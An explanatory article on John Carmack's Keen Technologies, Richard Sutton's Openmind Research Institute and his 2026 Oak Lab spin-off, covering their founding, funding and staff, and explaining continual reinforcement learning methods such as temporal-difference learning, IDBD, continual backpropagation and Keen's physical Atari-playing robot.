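# Keen Technologies and Openmind: John Carmack's and Richard Sutton's AGI ventures

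## What are Keen Technologies and Openmind, and who leads them now?

Keen Technologies is a small private company in Dallas, Texas. The video-game programmer John Carmack founded it in 2022 to do research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The computer scientist Richard Sutton and colleagues started the Openmind Research Institute, a Canadian non-profit with much the same scientific interests, in Edmonton, Alberta, in 2023. Carmack still heads Keen. Openmind's president is Joseph Modayil, who worked with Sutton at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Sutton belonged to both organisations for almost three years, until July 2026, when he left Keen to found a third venture, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed.

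AGI is AI that can learn and do the range of intellectual tasks that people can. People differ on how much ability that takes. *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner*, a profile from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton, sets the bar at "near human levels" of performance. Carmack's first target is much lower. He hopes to have a prototype with roughly the general intelligence of a toddler by about 2030.

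In this field, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them and receives reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. A program learning the board game Go this way may receive a reward only when it wins, so it must work out over many games which moves helped. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it usually receives further training afterward. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one.

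Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with his long-time collaborator Andrew Barto for that work. He and Carmack both chose to build on reinforcement learning while most of the industry's money was going into LLMs.

### Carmack starts a company

Carmack came to AI from outside the field. At Id Software he was lead programmer on Doom and Quake, the games that defined the first-person shooter. He built reusable rockets at Armadillo Aerospace, and in 2012 his work on the Oculus Rift headset prototype helped to revive virtual reality. He became chief technology officer of Oculus, which Meta bought in 2014, and he was still consulting for Meta when he founded Keen. In his slides for a 2025 talk, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, he summarized the company's background as "OpenAI", "Doing the reading" and "Research,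 not product", and noted that there were still fundamental discoveries to make. Sutton's writings, which Carmack has called "formative to my AI education", were a large part of that reading.

Keen announced its first funding, $20 million, in August 2022. According to Amii's press release *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), the lead investors were Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; Daniel Gross, the founder of Cue; Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe; Tobi Lütke of Shopify; the chip designer Jim Keller; and two investment firms, Sequoia Capital and Capital Factory. Carmack left his role at Meta that December to concentrate on AGI. *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive to counter industry 'groupthink'* (Snyder, 2023) described his exit as somewhat messy, and Carmack later said that bureaucracy and crippling inefficiency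 hampered Meta.

### Sutton loses one laboratory and joins two

In January 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that it would close DeepMind's Edmonton office as part of a plan to cut 12,000 jobs. Sutton had led the 27-person office. DeepMind offered to keep its researchers if they moved to another site. Sutton and the two other senior figures, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, chose to stay in Alberta.

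Sutton moved to the University of Alberta in 2003, during a slump in AI research and while in remission from a cancer he had expected to kill him. He told the story in a 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and attributed his persistence to habit or possibly vanity.

The end of his DeepMind job seems to have suited Sutton. Interviewed for *AI pioneer eyes new Alberta-based venture after parting ways with Google’s DeepMind* (Snyder, 2023), he called language models "the flavour of the month, or maybe the flavour of the decade" and said they were a poor route to fundamental progress. He also complained that at DeepMind "we weren't entirely our own masters". He wanted a small, independent research body but had not yet decided whether it should be an open-source non-profit or a startup. By the end of the year he had a position at both a non-profit, Openmind,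 and a startup, Keen.

The non-profit came first. When The Logic's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton announces new venture Open Mind Research* appeared in 2023, the team was Sutton, Modayil as research scientist, and Melanie Marvin, who ran operations. Modayil and Marvin had both worked at DeepMind's Alberta office. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* reported in June 2023 that the three had pledged to carry out the Alberta Plan, a twelve-step research programme that Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski had published the year before.

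On 25 September 2023, Sutton and Carmack announced at Amii's headquarters in Edmonton that Sutton would join Keen. According to Snyder, Sutton was to lead research into the core principles of AI, including what intelligence is and how a machine can learn it. Both men presented the partnership as a break with the rest of the field. Carmack said the industry had plenty of money and computing power but was "dominated by fashions that may yet hinder important breakthroughs", and Sutton called himself a bit of a rebel.

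While at Keen, Sutton remained a professor at the University of Alberta and chief scientific advisor and fellow at Amii. He also kept his research chair from CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. He did not move to Dallas, which suited Keen because its team was spread over several countries. Sutton was the company's best-known scientist, but he could leave at little personal risk because he had a salary and a laboratory in Alberta.

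### Openmind's rules and its Huawei money

Openmind began work in Edmonton in late November 2023. The Globe and Mail reported at the time that the institute's first large grant, $4.8 million (presumably Canadian dollars), was coming from Huawei Canada, the local arm of the Chinese technology company. China Watch Canada reposted the article as *Prominent AI researcher launches new Alberta lab with funding from Huawei* (2023).

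The grant caused unease because it came from Huawei and bypassed Sutton's university. In 2021 the federal government had restricted Huawei's ability to work with publicly funded Canadian universities. The company could still deal with individual researchers, according to *UAlberta professor launches Openmind Research Institute with Huawei funding*, Academica's summary of the Globe's report. Sutton was a professor at one of those universities, but he was to run Openmind separately from that post, so the grant was within the rules. A critic could still object that Huawei's money was reaching the same professor by another route.

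In response, Openmind was "adamant" that Huawei could not influence its research. It also promised to publish everything, with neither the institute nor Huawei seeking intellectual property rights, a point that The Peak's *Huawei backs new Canadian AI lab* also reported. Outsiders can check the second promise more easily than the first, because they can see whether papers and code are public. That promise resolves the worry that Huawei was buying exclusive access to Canadian research, but not the wider worry that Huawei would benefit, because Huawei can use open results too. The public has only the institute's word that Huawei cannot influence its choice of topics, although the Alberta Plan had set out the agenda in print more than a year before the grant.

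In March 2026, the Openmind Research Institute still promised on its home page to share all its results, for example as papers and open-source code, and to place no intellectual property restrictions on them. It called the Alberta Plan a starting point from which its research would "undoubtedly" deviate as evidence came in. It listed Modayil as founder, president and research director, Sutton and Randy Goebel as the other two founders, Allen Lau and Omar Rana as board members, and Donna Wong as operations manager. Marvin had looked after operations in 2023.

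Openmind's main programme is a research fellowship. It had four fellows that March (Kris De Asis, Arsalan Sharifnassab, John Martin and Sorina Lupu) and was taking applications for more. Fellows can already have research experience. Martin, for example, was a research scientist at Intel Labs until 2024 and, according to his *Formal Bio*, is also an adjunct professor at the University of Alberta.

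Openmind's home page had an appeal for financial support but listed no donors. The only sizeable grant on the public record is Huawei's, from three years ago. There is no public information on how long that grant was meant to last, whether Huawei has renewed it, or who else pays for the fellows.

### A very small company

Keen remains small and has hardly grown. Snyder called it a five-person company in September 2023, but did not make clear whether the five included Sutton. In May 2025, Carmack's slides listed "Six researchers today": Sutton, Modayil, Javed, Carmack, Gloria Kennickell and Lucas Nestler. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first may count all staff while the second counts only researchers.

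Three of the six came from Sutton's circle in Alberta. Javed had finished a master's degree under someone else and was about to take a job in industry when he joined a project with Sutton. After about six months, the two turned the work into a doctoral thesis proposal. Modayil had been at DeepMind's Edmonton office and was by then at Openmind.

Modayil's double role is unusual. He appeared among Keen's researchers in 2025 and as Openmind's president in 2026. The two organizations pursue closely related questions, but Keen has venture investors, who normally expect a company to own what its staff discover, while Openmind is a charity-like body that has promised not to own anything. There is no sign of a quarrel over this, and Keen has described its work as research with no product in view, which makes the overlap matter less for now. But there is no public information on how Modayil divides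 his time or which of his results fall under Openmind's promise. This would matter if Keen found something worth selling.

### The split of July 2026

On 13 July 2026, Sutton and Javed announced that they were leaving Keen to found Oak Lab. Sutton praised Carmack and the company in a post on X. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* quotes him as writing that he and Javed had "broken away to start our own startup" and would follow "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence".

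Sutton wrote that both groups believe in reinforcement learning and hold that intelligence "is created and maintained from run-time experience", meaning from what happens to a system while it is in use. He called current deep learning, the standard way of training neural networks with many layers, "weak and inefficient", and said that it needed "not more tweaks, but fundamentally new ideas". The quotations are in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. Sutton did not accuse Keen of tweaking, but his criticism comes right after "Like Keen" and opens with "But", so it is natural to read it as a disagreement with Keen about tools. He may have called the two paths only "slightly" different partly out of courtesy, since one calls for a thorough reworking of deep learning and the other keeps it.

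BetaKit, The Next Web and The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* all relied on Sutton's announcement and Oak Lab's own material, and none quoted Carmack. It is unknown whether Carmack agrees with Sutton's account of the difference, or whether he tried to keep the two men from leaving.

Oak Lab is based in Toronto, according to The Decoder. It is a startup like Keen rather than a non-profit like Openmind, and its long-term aim is to build an agent that learns continually on about 20 watts of power. Javed said in the Sequoia Capital interview that the founders already had most of the initial team in mind, people who had thought about the same ideas for a long time. He said they plan to start small and grow slowly to "maybe a handful or two or three", because every recruit "has to come to see what we see" and few people do.

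Javed also gave a reason for working outside the big AI companies. He argued that new methods will perform worse before they perform better, and that a company that depends on a product can't accept the temporary drop. That is a fair reason not to join Google or OpenAI, but it explains less about leaving Keen, which had no product to protect. The technical disagreement is probably the better explanation for his departure.

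Oak Lab has not announced a funding round. In the same interview, Sutton mentioned that he had talked with his hosts at Sequoia that day about investing. Sequoia co-led Keen's 2022 round, so it may end up backing both sides of the split, but whether it has invested in Oak Lab is not public.

### Who remains

The departures of Sutton and Javed would leave Carmack, Modayil, Kennickell and Nestler from the six-person research team that Carmack presented in May 2025. Keen may have hired or lost others since, and it has not published a roster. It is fairly safe to say that the company has lost a third of that team, including its most eminent scientist and one of his closest collaborators. The only publicly recorded investment in Keen is the $20 million from 2022. The company has not disclosed how much of it is left or whether the investors have added to it.

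Sutton appears to be keeping his Alberta posts. In March 2026 his home page listed him as a professor at the University of Alberta, principal investigator of its Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Intelligence Lab, holder of the CIFAR chair and chief scientific advisor at Amii, in addition to his job at Keen. He is leaving Keen, according to the July reports, which mention no other resignation. It is less clear how he will combine a university post in Edmonton with a startup in Toronto.

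His role at Openmind was already loose before the split. The institute listed him as a founder, but not as an executive or board member, while Modayil was president and directed the research. He does not have to give up the title of founder because of Oak Lab. Whether he still takes part in the institute's research or helps raise money for it is not public.

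## How is an agent supposed to learn everything from its own experience?

Sutton took the same technical programme to Openmind, Keen and Oak Lab. Its aim is an agent with a simple, general design that learns for as long as it runs. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022), the agent learns only from its own observations, actions and rewards, with no training phase and no prepared data set. Most companies instead train a neural network and freeze its weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned, before anyone uses it.

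### The big world hypothesis

The argument that an agent should never stop learning starts from the claim that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Javed and Sutton made this claim in a short 2024 paper, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes. An agent that small can't store the right response to every situation, so it has to approximate. An approximation that suits one part of the world will suit another part badly, so the agent has to relearn when it moves or its surroundings change.

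*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy problem. A network with five internal units had to predict the outputs of a network with 100. The larger network stayed fixed, but the inputs slowly changed. The best five-unit approximation depended on the current inputs, so the small network had to keep adjusting.

Faster computers may not remove the problem. Javed and Sutton argue that the world becomes more complex as computing power grows, because it contains other agents. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed said the two largest AI systems could not model each other, since they would be equally complex. This is convincing where an agent must predict its equals in detail, but many tasks need only a rough model. His interviewer raised self-driving cars, which some companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied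 that engineers have to keep correcting the simulation by hand, and that an agent should learn and correct its own. He thus concedes that simulation can work and objects to the human labour it takes, which is a weaker claim than the hypothesis.

The main rival to the big world hypothesis is the platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, which holds that large models converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve. If that is right, an agent trained in a good enough learned simulator should cope with the real world without further learning. The question is open. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes the big world hypothesis, and in its experiments ordinary deep networks had trouble adapting continually.

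### Learning from one prediction to the next

An agent that receives reward only now and then needs a way to learn in between. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton (1988) developed into a general method, supplies one. The agent keeps an estimate v(S) of the future reward it can expect from each situation, or state, S. One step later it is in a new state, S′, and has a slightly better-informed estimate. The gap between the two is the temporal-difference error:

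δ = R + γ v(S′) − v(S)

Here R is the reward for the step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a robot in a corridor expects a future reward of 5. It moves forward, gets a reward of −1 for the battery power it uses, and sees its charger, a state it values at 8. With γ at 0.9, the error is −1 + 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 1.2, so the corridor was better than the robot had estimated. If the step size, which sets how far each update goes, is 0.1, the corridor's value rises to 5 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 5.12. The robot has updated its estimate before reaching the charger, and on later trips the corridor's higher value will raise the value of the room before it.

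Arthur Samuel's early checkers program worked in a similar way, adjusting its evaluation of one position by comparing it with its evaluation of the next. Temporal-difference learning is the most mature part of Sutton's programme, and it needs no human labels.

### How a single stream erases old knowledge

In a very small world, the agent could keep its values in a table. In a large world, it needs a neural network, which uses the same weights for many situations, so correcting the value of one situation can make the values of others less accurate.

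Suppose a network has three inputs with the weights 1, 1 and 0. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. In the kitchen, the first two inputs equal 1 and the third is 0, and the network correctly predicts 2. In the hall, the first and third inputs equal 1 and the second is 0. The right answer is 3, but the network predicts 1, an error of 2. With a step size of 0.5, ordinary learning adds 1 to each of the two active weights, so the weights become 2, 1 and 1. The hall prediction is now right, but the kitchen prediction has risen to 3.

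If examples from the two rooms alternated, the network would soon learn weights that suit both. Developers get this effect by shuffling their training data. An agent that spends all day in the hall sees only the hall and gradually forgets what it learned about the kitchen, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Javed gives the example of the coding assistant Cursor, whose makers get around this by pooling data from many users before each update. A household robot has only its own stream of experience. Many reinforcement-learning systems store old experience and replay it, but the Alberta Plan favors agents that process each event fully as it happens.

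Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable". His cure is to learn a separate step size for each weight and to keep introducing new units.

### A step size for every weight

The kitchen example shows why separate step sizes could help. If the first weight had a step size of 0 and the third a step size of 1, the whole correction would go to the third weight. The weights would become 1, 1 and 2, and both predictions would be right, but it is hard to know which weights to protect.

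Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, proposed a way to learn this, called Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta (IDBD). For each weight w, the algorithm stores two more numbers: β, the logarithm of the step size α, and h, a fading record of the weight's recent changes. When an input x arrives and the prediction misses its target by δ, the algorithm makes four updates in order:

β ← β + θ δ x h

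α ← e^β

w ← w + α δ x

h ← (1 − α x²)⁺ h + α δ x

The number θ sets how fast step sizes change, and the ⁺ replaces a negative value with zero. The product δx gives the direction of the latest correction. α grows if that direction matches recent corrections, because the earlier steps were too small, and shrinks if corrections keep reversing.

Suppose the right answer is always twice the first input, and the second input is noise. Both weights start at 0, with step sizes of 0.1. Let θ be 0.5, a large value that makes the effect visible at once.

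| | Useful input | Noisy input |
|---|---|---|
| Input at step 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight after step 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Record h after step 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Input at step 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Change in β at step 2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Step size after step 2 | 0.122 | 0.082 |
| Weight after step 2 | 0.444 | 0.036 |

At step 1 the network predicts 0, the correct answer is 2, and both weights rise equally. At step 2 the two inputs' contributions cancel, so the prediction and the error are the same as before. The useful input's correction points the same way as at step 1, so its step size grows, while the noisy input's correction reverses, so its step size shrinks. After two steps, the weights are moving toward their correct values of 2 for the useful input and 0 for the noisy one.

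*Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) compared IDBD with Adam and RMSProp, two standard methods for adjusting step sizes. In one test, the correct value of one weight stayed at 0 while that of the other kept flipping between −1 and 1. The best step sizes were 0 for the first weight and about 0.33 for the second. IDBD moved towards these values, while RMSProp raised or lowered both step sizes together and in two of three runs ended further from them than it began. In a second test, with 15 constant weights and five flipping ones, IDBD did as well as a method designed with knowledge of which weights were constant. Adam and RMSProp did slightly worse than plain learning with one fixed step size. They scale each weight's step by the typical size of its corrections, and in this test those sizes were all alike.

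These were linear problems with at most 20 weights. IDBD also has its own tuning problem, because the best θ shifted by five orders of magnitude when the researchers changed the scale of the correct weights. Others have extended IDBD to temporal-difference learning and multi-layer networks, but Degris and colleagues still called practical step-size optimization in deep networks an open question. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) notes that Adam and RMSProp are still often used for continual learning despite the 2024 result. This is understandable, since both have a long record in deep networks, which IDBD lacks.

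Protecting old knowledge also makes it harder to revise, because a weight with a tiny step size adapts slowly if what it encodes stops being true. Javed wants agents that can still adapt when this happens. He gave the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and, over two or three years, learn to walk again by watching their feet. IDBD can enlarge a step size again when successive corrections start to push the weight in the same direction, but nobody has shown that it does so well enough in a large network.

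### Replacing the units that do least

The other part of Sutton's solution addresses loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning anything new. This is different from forgetting, which is the loss of old knowledge. A network's random starting weights give its units a variety of behaviours. After long training, many units become inactive or duplicate one another, leaving little variety for new learning to use.

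Dohare, Sutton and colleagues designed continual backpropagation to restore it. Backpropagation is the standard method for working out how each weight should change. The new algorithm also gives every unit a usefulness score, which is a running average of the size of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. For example, a unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.1 contributes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to its average, and a unit with zero output contributes nothing. From time to time, the algorithm replaces the lowest-scoring unit by giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit adds nothing to the network's output at first. Because the new unit would then have the lowest score, the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. In one layer of 512 units, the algorithm replaced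 about one unit every 200 updates.

The 2024 experiments, published in Nature, tested this on image recognition and simulated robots. For Continual ImageNet, the researchers used a well-known image collection to make a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses, after training on 1,200 images. Standard networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse. Continual backpropagation kept its ability to learn and performed best of the methods tested across 5,000 tasks.

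Another test added classes to an image-classification problem five at a time until there were 100. A standard network ended 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch, and continual backpropagation closed that gap. The worst failure was in a simulated ant-like robot learning to walk. With a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although its surroundings had not changed. With continual backpropagation and a slight penalty on large weights, it was still improving at 50 million steps.

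The study concluded that sustained deep learning needs a random component. Its results are less clear-cut, because the penalty on large weights, which involves no randomness, kept standard networks improving for at least 5,000 tasks on Continual ImageNet. Randomness helped further there and mattered more in some other tests. The experiments also weren't designed to measure forgetting. In the 100-class test, the researchers kept training on the old classes so that forgetting would not affect the result. The experiments support Sutton on learning new things, but they do not show that forgetting is "totally curable".

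### What later work found

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree that loss of plasticity is real. The original ImageNet test was flawed because the researchers reset the network's output layer at each new task, which gave the network a hint that the task had changed. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) dropped the reset, ran 2,000 tasks and still treated loss of plasticity as a problem to explain. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) found that switching to continual backpropagation partway through training restored variety and separated units that had become copies of one another.

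The test closest to today's language models came from the company Zyphra, and its lead author had also co-written the Nature study. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained GPT-style models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion word pieces of each. After every round, they measured how efficiently a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. Models with 5 million and 12 million parameters (weights, not counting the vocabulary table) became worse at this right after the first round. A model with 83 million began to decline only after the seventh. The largest, with 314 million, improved by more than 1.5% before it also began to decline. Larger models declined later, but the delay grew more slowly than their size. The researchers also found signs of plasticity loss when the mix of languages never changed.

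In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026), who work at Sutton's university, dispute how much this matters. Most earlier tests switched tasks abruptly. Liu and Mou blended each task into the next and found that networks stayed plastic far longer. They argue that the real world usually changes gradually, as when "sick" slowly gained the sense of "cool", so the standard tests may exaggerate the problem. Gradual change doesn't seem to completely solve the problem, though, because the ant robot failed in an unchanging world, and so did Zyphra's language models to a lesser degree.

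*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that Sutton's remedy, continual backpropagation, generally did no better on simulated robot-control tasks than the standard algorithm it was added to. The study suggests that the agent's main difficulty on those tasks was retaining what it had learned. If so, something like learned step sizes is needed more urgently, though there is less evidence for that remedy in deep networks.

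### From the Alberta Plan to OaK

The Alberta Plan arranges these pieces in twelve steps. Steps 1 and 2 cover continual learning from examples, first with given features (the signals a network uses to describe a situation) and then with features the network finds itself. Steps 3 to 6 extend this to predicting future signals and choosing actions. Steps 7 to 9 add planning and a first complete prototype, whose world model predicts only one time step ahead. Steps 10 and 11 introduce actions that last many time steps and lead to a design called Oak. Step 12 is a system that amplifies the intelligence of a person or another agent.

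Sutton and colleagues described this plan in 2022 as a draft for the next five to ten years, with work on several steps at once. Step 2 of the twelve, continual deep learning, was still unfinished in 2026. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that year that it was almost the most important step because it "unlocks everything else", and that he hoped to have it in the next couple of years.

Sutton presented a fuller version of the design, now spelled OaK, in 2025. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), all its components learn continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent builds abstractions in a repeating five-stage cycle.

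A household robot can illustrate the cycle. It first builds a feature from its camera signals that is high when a door is open. It then sets itself the subtask of making that feature high, while still counting ordinary penalties such as battery use. By practising, it learns an option, which is a way of behaving with a rule for when to stop, in this case turning the handle and pushing until the door is open. Next it learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way. Finally, it uses the model to plan without imagining each movement of its arm. If opening the door carries a penalty of 3 and leads to a state worth 10, the option is worth about 7, which is better than a detour worth 5. The robot can then build new features on the old ones and discard any features, options or models that prove useless.

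These parts are at very different stages of development. Temporal-difference learning works and is widely used. Algorithms also exist for learning an option once someone has specified the subtask, and for learning a model of that option. The Alberta Plan called model learning clear in concept but "challenging and underexplored", and named perception, the way an agent summarizes its situation, as perhaps the least understood component. Continual backpropagation supplies new features at random, a crude start on the first stage of the cycle.

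Sutton said in the interview that the field has no examples of an agent that learns a model and then plans with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero is one, having done this for board games and Atari games in 2019. Javed's narrower claim, that nobody has done it with abstractions the agent discovered for itself, is easier to defend. No complete OaK agent exists yet. Sutton said Oak Lab will implement the design "if everything goes right".

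### A trillion parameters on 20 watts

Oak Lab wants its agent to have a trillion parameters and run on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Sutton defended the target by arguing that if computers double in efficiency every 18 months, they will double between six and seven times in ten years, becoming about a hundred times more efficient. A machine that needs 20 watts then would need about 2,000 watts today.

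The arithmetic is right for ten years but not for the "five to ten years" the founders also mentioned. After five years at that pace, the machine would be only ten times as efficient and would still need 200 watts. The result also depends heavily on the pace. If efficiency doubled every two and a half years instead, it would improve 16-fold in a decade, and the machine would still need 125 watts.

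Javed admitted that the target is impossible with current technology, because just storing a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton's favoured algorithm, IDBD, makes this harder because it keeps two extra numbers, β and h, for each weight. A frozen model needs only its weights while in use, but an agent that never stops learning with IDBD would have to hold about three trillion numbers. It would also need power to compute with them and update them.

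The starting figure of 2,000 watts is unproven too. Javed thinks the right algorithm could already do better than that, but neither founder pointed to a system that does. Oak Lab could test this claim now by building a continually learning agent of that size that runs on 2,000 watts, whereas the 20-watt target requires better hardware.

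## What has Keen built, and how does Carmack's 2030 forecast stand?

Keen's main result so far is a robot that learns to play Atari games by moving a joystick. The company has published much less than a complete OaK agent. Carmack never promised quick progress, and in 2023 he explained why he thought a tiny company might still find something the large laboratories had missed.

### The case for a small team

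In a February 2023 interview, Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack’s ‘Different Path’ to Artificial General Intelligence*, Carmack guessed that the field was "a half-dozen more insights away" from an artificial equivalent of a biological agent. He expected that, once someone had those insights, the program would take a few tens of thousands of lines of code, compared with 20 to 30 million for the Chrome browser. A person's DNA contains less than a gigabyte of information, and he estimated that the part specifying the brain is about 40 megabytes. He reasoned that if so few instructions can produce human intelligence, one programmer could write something equivalent.

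This argument bears more on how hard the program is to write than on how hard it is to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at those 40 megabytes, and a short program can be as hard to discover as a long one. The program may also need a lot of computing power to run. Carmack spoke of "a simple program exploited at massive scale", and he planned to add computing power after several years of small experiments.

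Carmack thought the problem would take a decade and did not want to spend Keen's $20 million in two years. He wanted the missing insights before he would "waste $100 million of someone's money" on a warehouse of GPUs, the graphics chips that train most neural networks. He said the work probably wouldn't succeed, but a couple of percent chance at something worth trillions was "not a bad bet". At 2% and $1 trillion, the bet is worth $20 billion on average, a thousand times the money raised. That is weak support for Keen in particular, because a prize that large would justify spending $20 million even if the chance of success were 1 in 50,000.

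Carmack's better argument was that he would add variety to the field. The big laboratories hire from the same pool of academics, and each could reproduce the others' image generators within a couple of months. He compared himself to one of the random starting points that machine-learning researchers use when they don't know where the best solution lies. A search that will probably fail can still be worth funding if nobody else is looking in the same place.

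By 2026, others were pursuing similar research with far more money. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) puts its April 2026 funding round at $1.1 billion, 55 times Keen's only announced round. Sequoia, one of Keen's investors, led the round with Lightspeed Ventures. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that the company chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs.

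Money lets a company test many ideas at once and may help it produce insights, though it doesn't guarantee them. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh, who runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement-learning algorithms. If that method works well, a company with more computing power will have more candidate insights, which would weaken Carmack's reason for staying small.

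### Why Atari?

Carmack gave the fullest public account of Keen's work in May 2025 at Upper Bound, Amii's annual conference in Edmonton. His slides listed several missteps. He had worked at too low a level, begun with games for the Sega Master System, a 1980s console, and tried to tackle video understanding too early. He had previously argued for small experiments first, but he now acknowledged that he had "avoided larger experiments too long".

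Keen then settled on the Atari 2600, an even older console. Researchers have tested learning programs on its games for years, so Keen could compare its results with theirs. The games are varied, and nobody designed them to favor a particular algorithm. Carmack rejected Pokémon and Minecraft for the time being because scrolling and 3D scenes would add difficulties, and because researchers using such games may be tempted to read the game's internal data instead of making the agent look at the screen.

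A DeepMind program reached human level on some of the Atari games in 2013, and the company's Agent57 did so on nearly all of them in 2020, according to Notes by Lex's *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots*. Carmack accepted that programs could reach good scores in most games, given enough time, but he objected to the conditions. The usual simulation pauses after each frame until the agent chooses an action, and many agents learn from several copies of a game at once. A person with a joystick plays one game, which keeps running while they decide what to do.

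### The robot and what it taught Keen

Keen therefore built a robot to play a physical Atari. A camera captured the screen, a laptop with a single GPU ran the learning algorithm during play, and three small motors moved the joystick and pressed the button. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes the robot as playing a real Atari console.

Reading the score turned out to be the trickiest part. Recognizing digits is a beginner's exercise in machine learning, but each game shows its score differently, and a misread digit gives the agent a false reward. Keen solved this with a custom box containing a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, which runs the games in emulation. Beside the picture, it displays the reward as a printed-looking pattern that software can read reliably. This makes experiments cleaner but removes some of the realism Carmack wanted, since an ordinary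 console doesn't label its rewards.

The joystick also caused problems because it could briefly trigger an action the agent had not chosen while moving from one position to another. Keen responded by letting the agent observe its own recent actions.

Agents that did best in simulation played poorly once Carmack added a lag between a decision and its effect. Many of them learn to predict the next picture from the action just taken. With a lag, the next picture shows the result of an earlier action, so the agent attributes that result to the wrong action. Temporal-difference learning worked better with the lag. Carmack wanted a fix that would work for any lag, not just a known one. His slides gave no scores for these comparisons, so the size of the effect is unclear.

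The robot learned to play decently within a few hours. Carmack thought human-level play looked feasible, "especially if talking to a remote big GPU", which suggests that Keen's modest hardware was limiting the agent.

### A benchmark for remembering

In the same talk, Carmack sketched a benchmark for comparing agents, though several of its numbers still had question marks. An agent would cycle through eight games three times, playing each game for 400,000 frames per cycle. That makes 9.6 million frames, or about 44 hours of play at 60 frames a second.

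Carmack's slide was ambiguous about whether the 400,000 frames were for one game or a whole cycle, but he said the total was close to the computing needed for Atari100k. That existing benchmark gives an agent 400,000 frames on each of 26 games, or 10.4 million in total, according to *Optimistic World Models* (2026). The totals are close only if Keen's allowance is also per game.

In Atari100k, the agent starts from scratch on every game, so forgetting earlier games doesn't lower its score. In Carmack's version, it would cycle through eight games, spending about 13 hours on the other seven before returning to the first. Nobody would tell it which game it was playing or reset its settings. Only the last cycle would count toward its score. An agent that forgot everything between visits would do about as well as a beginner with 400,000 frames of practice, while one that forgot nothing would have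 up to 1.2 million frames of practice. Carmack proposed to measure the beginner's level with BBF, an existing agent that learns Atari games from little data.

The benchmark would also reward transfer, meaning the use of skills from one game in another. Carmack wanted an agent with years of simulated play not to "play like an idiot at the start" of a new game. This has been hard to achieve. He cited Gato, a DeepMind model trained on many tasks, for which training from scratch on a game worked better than starting from the trained model.

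A single total for the last cycle would mix these abilities, because an agent could score well either by remembering well or by learning unusually fast. Keen could separate the two by also reporting how far an agent's score drops between visits and how quickly it learns each new game in the first cycle.

Agents could also succeed by storing every picture. At 160 × 210 pixels per picture and one byte per pixel, the whole test would take up about 323 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. An agent could keep practising old games from these recordings while it played new ones. Carmack asked whether "a giant replay buffer" would be enough. Such an agent might be useful, but it would avoid the problem of catastrophic forgetting, which Sutton wants to solve within the network.

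Keen has not published results on this benchmark, but others have run similar tests. For instance, *ARROW* (2026) trained agents on six Atari games in sequence, and in one version split the same amount of practice into two cycles.

### The 2026 paper

Carmack had promised to release the robot as open source, and Keen did so about a year later. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build one for under $1,000 and provides the code. Sutton and Carmack are among its five authors.

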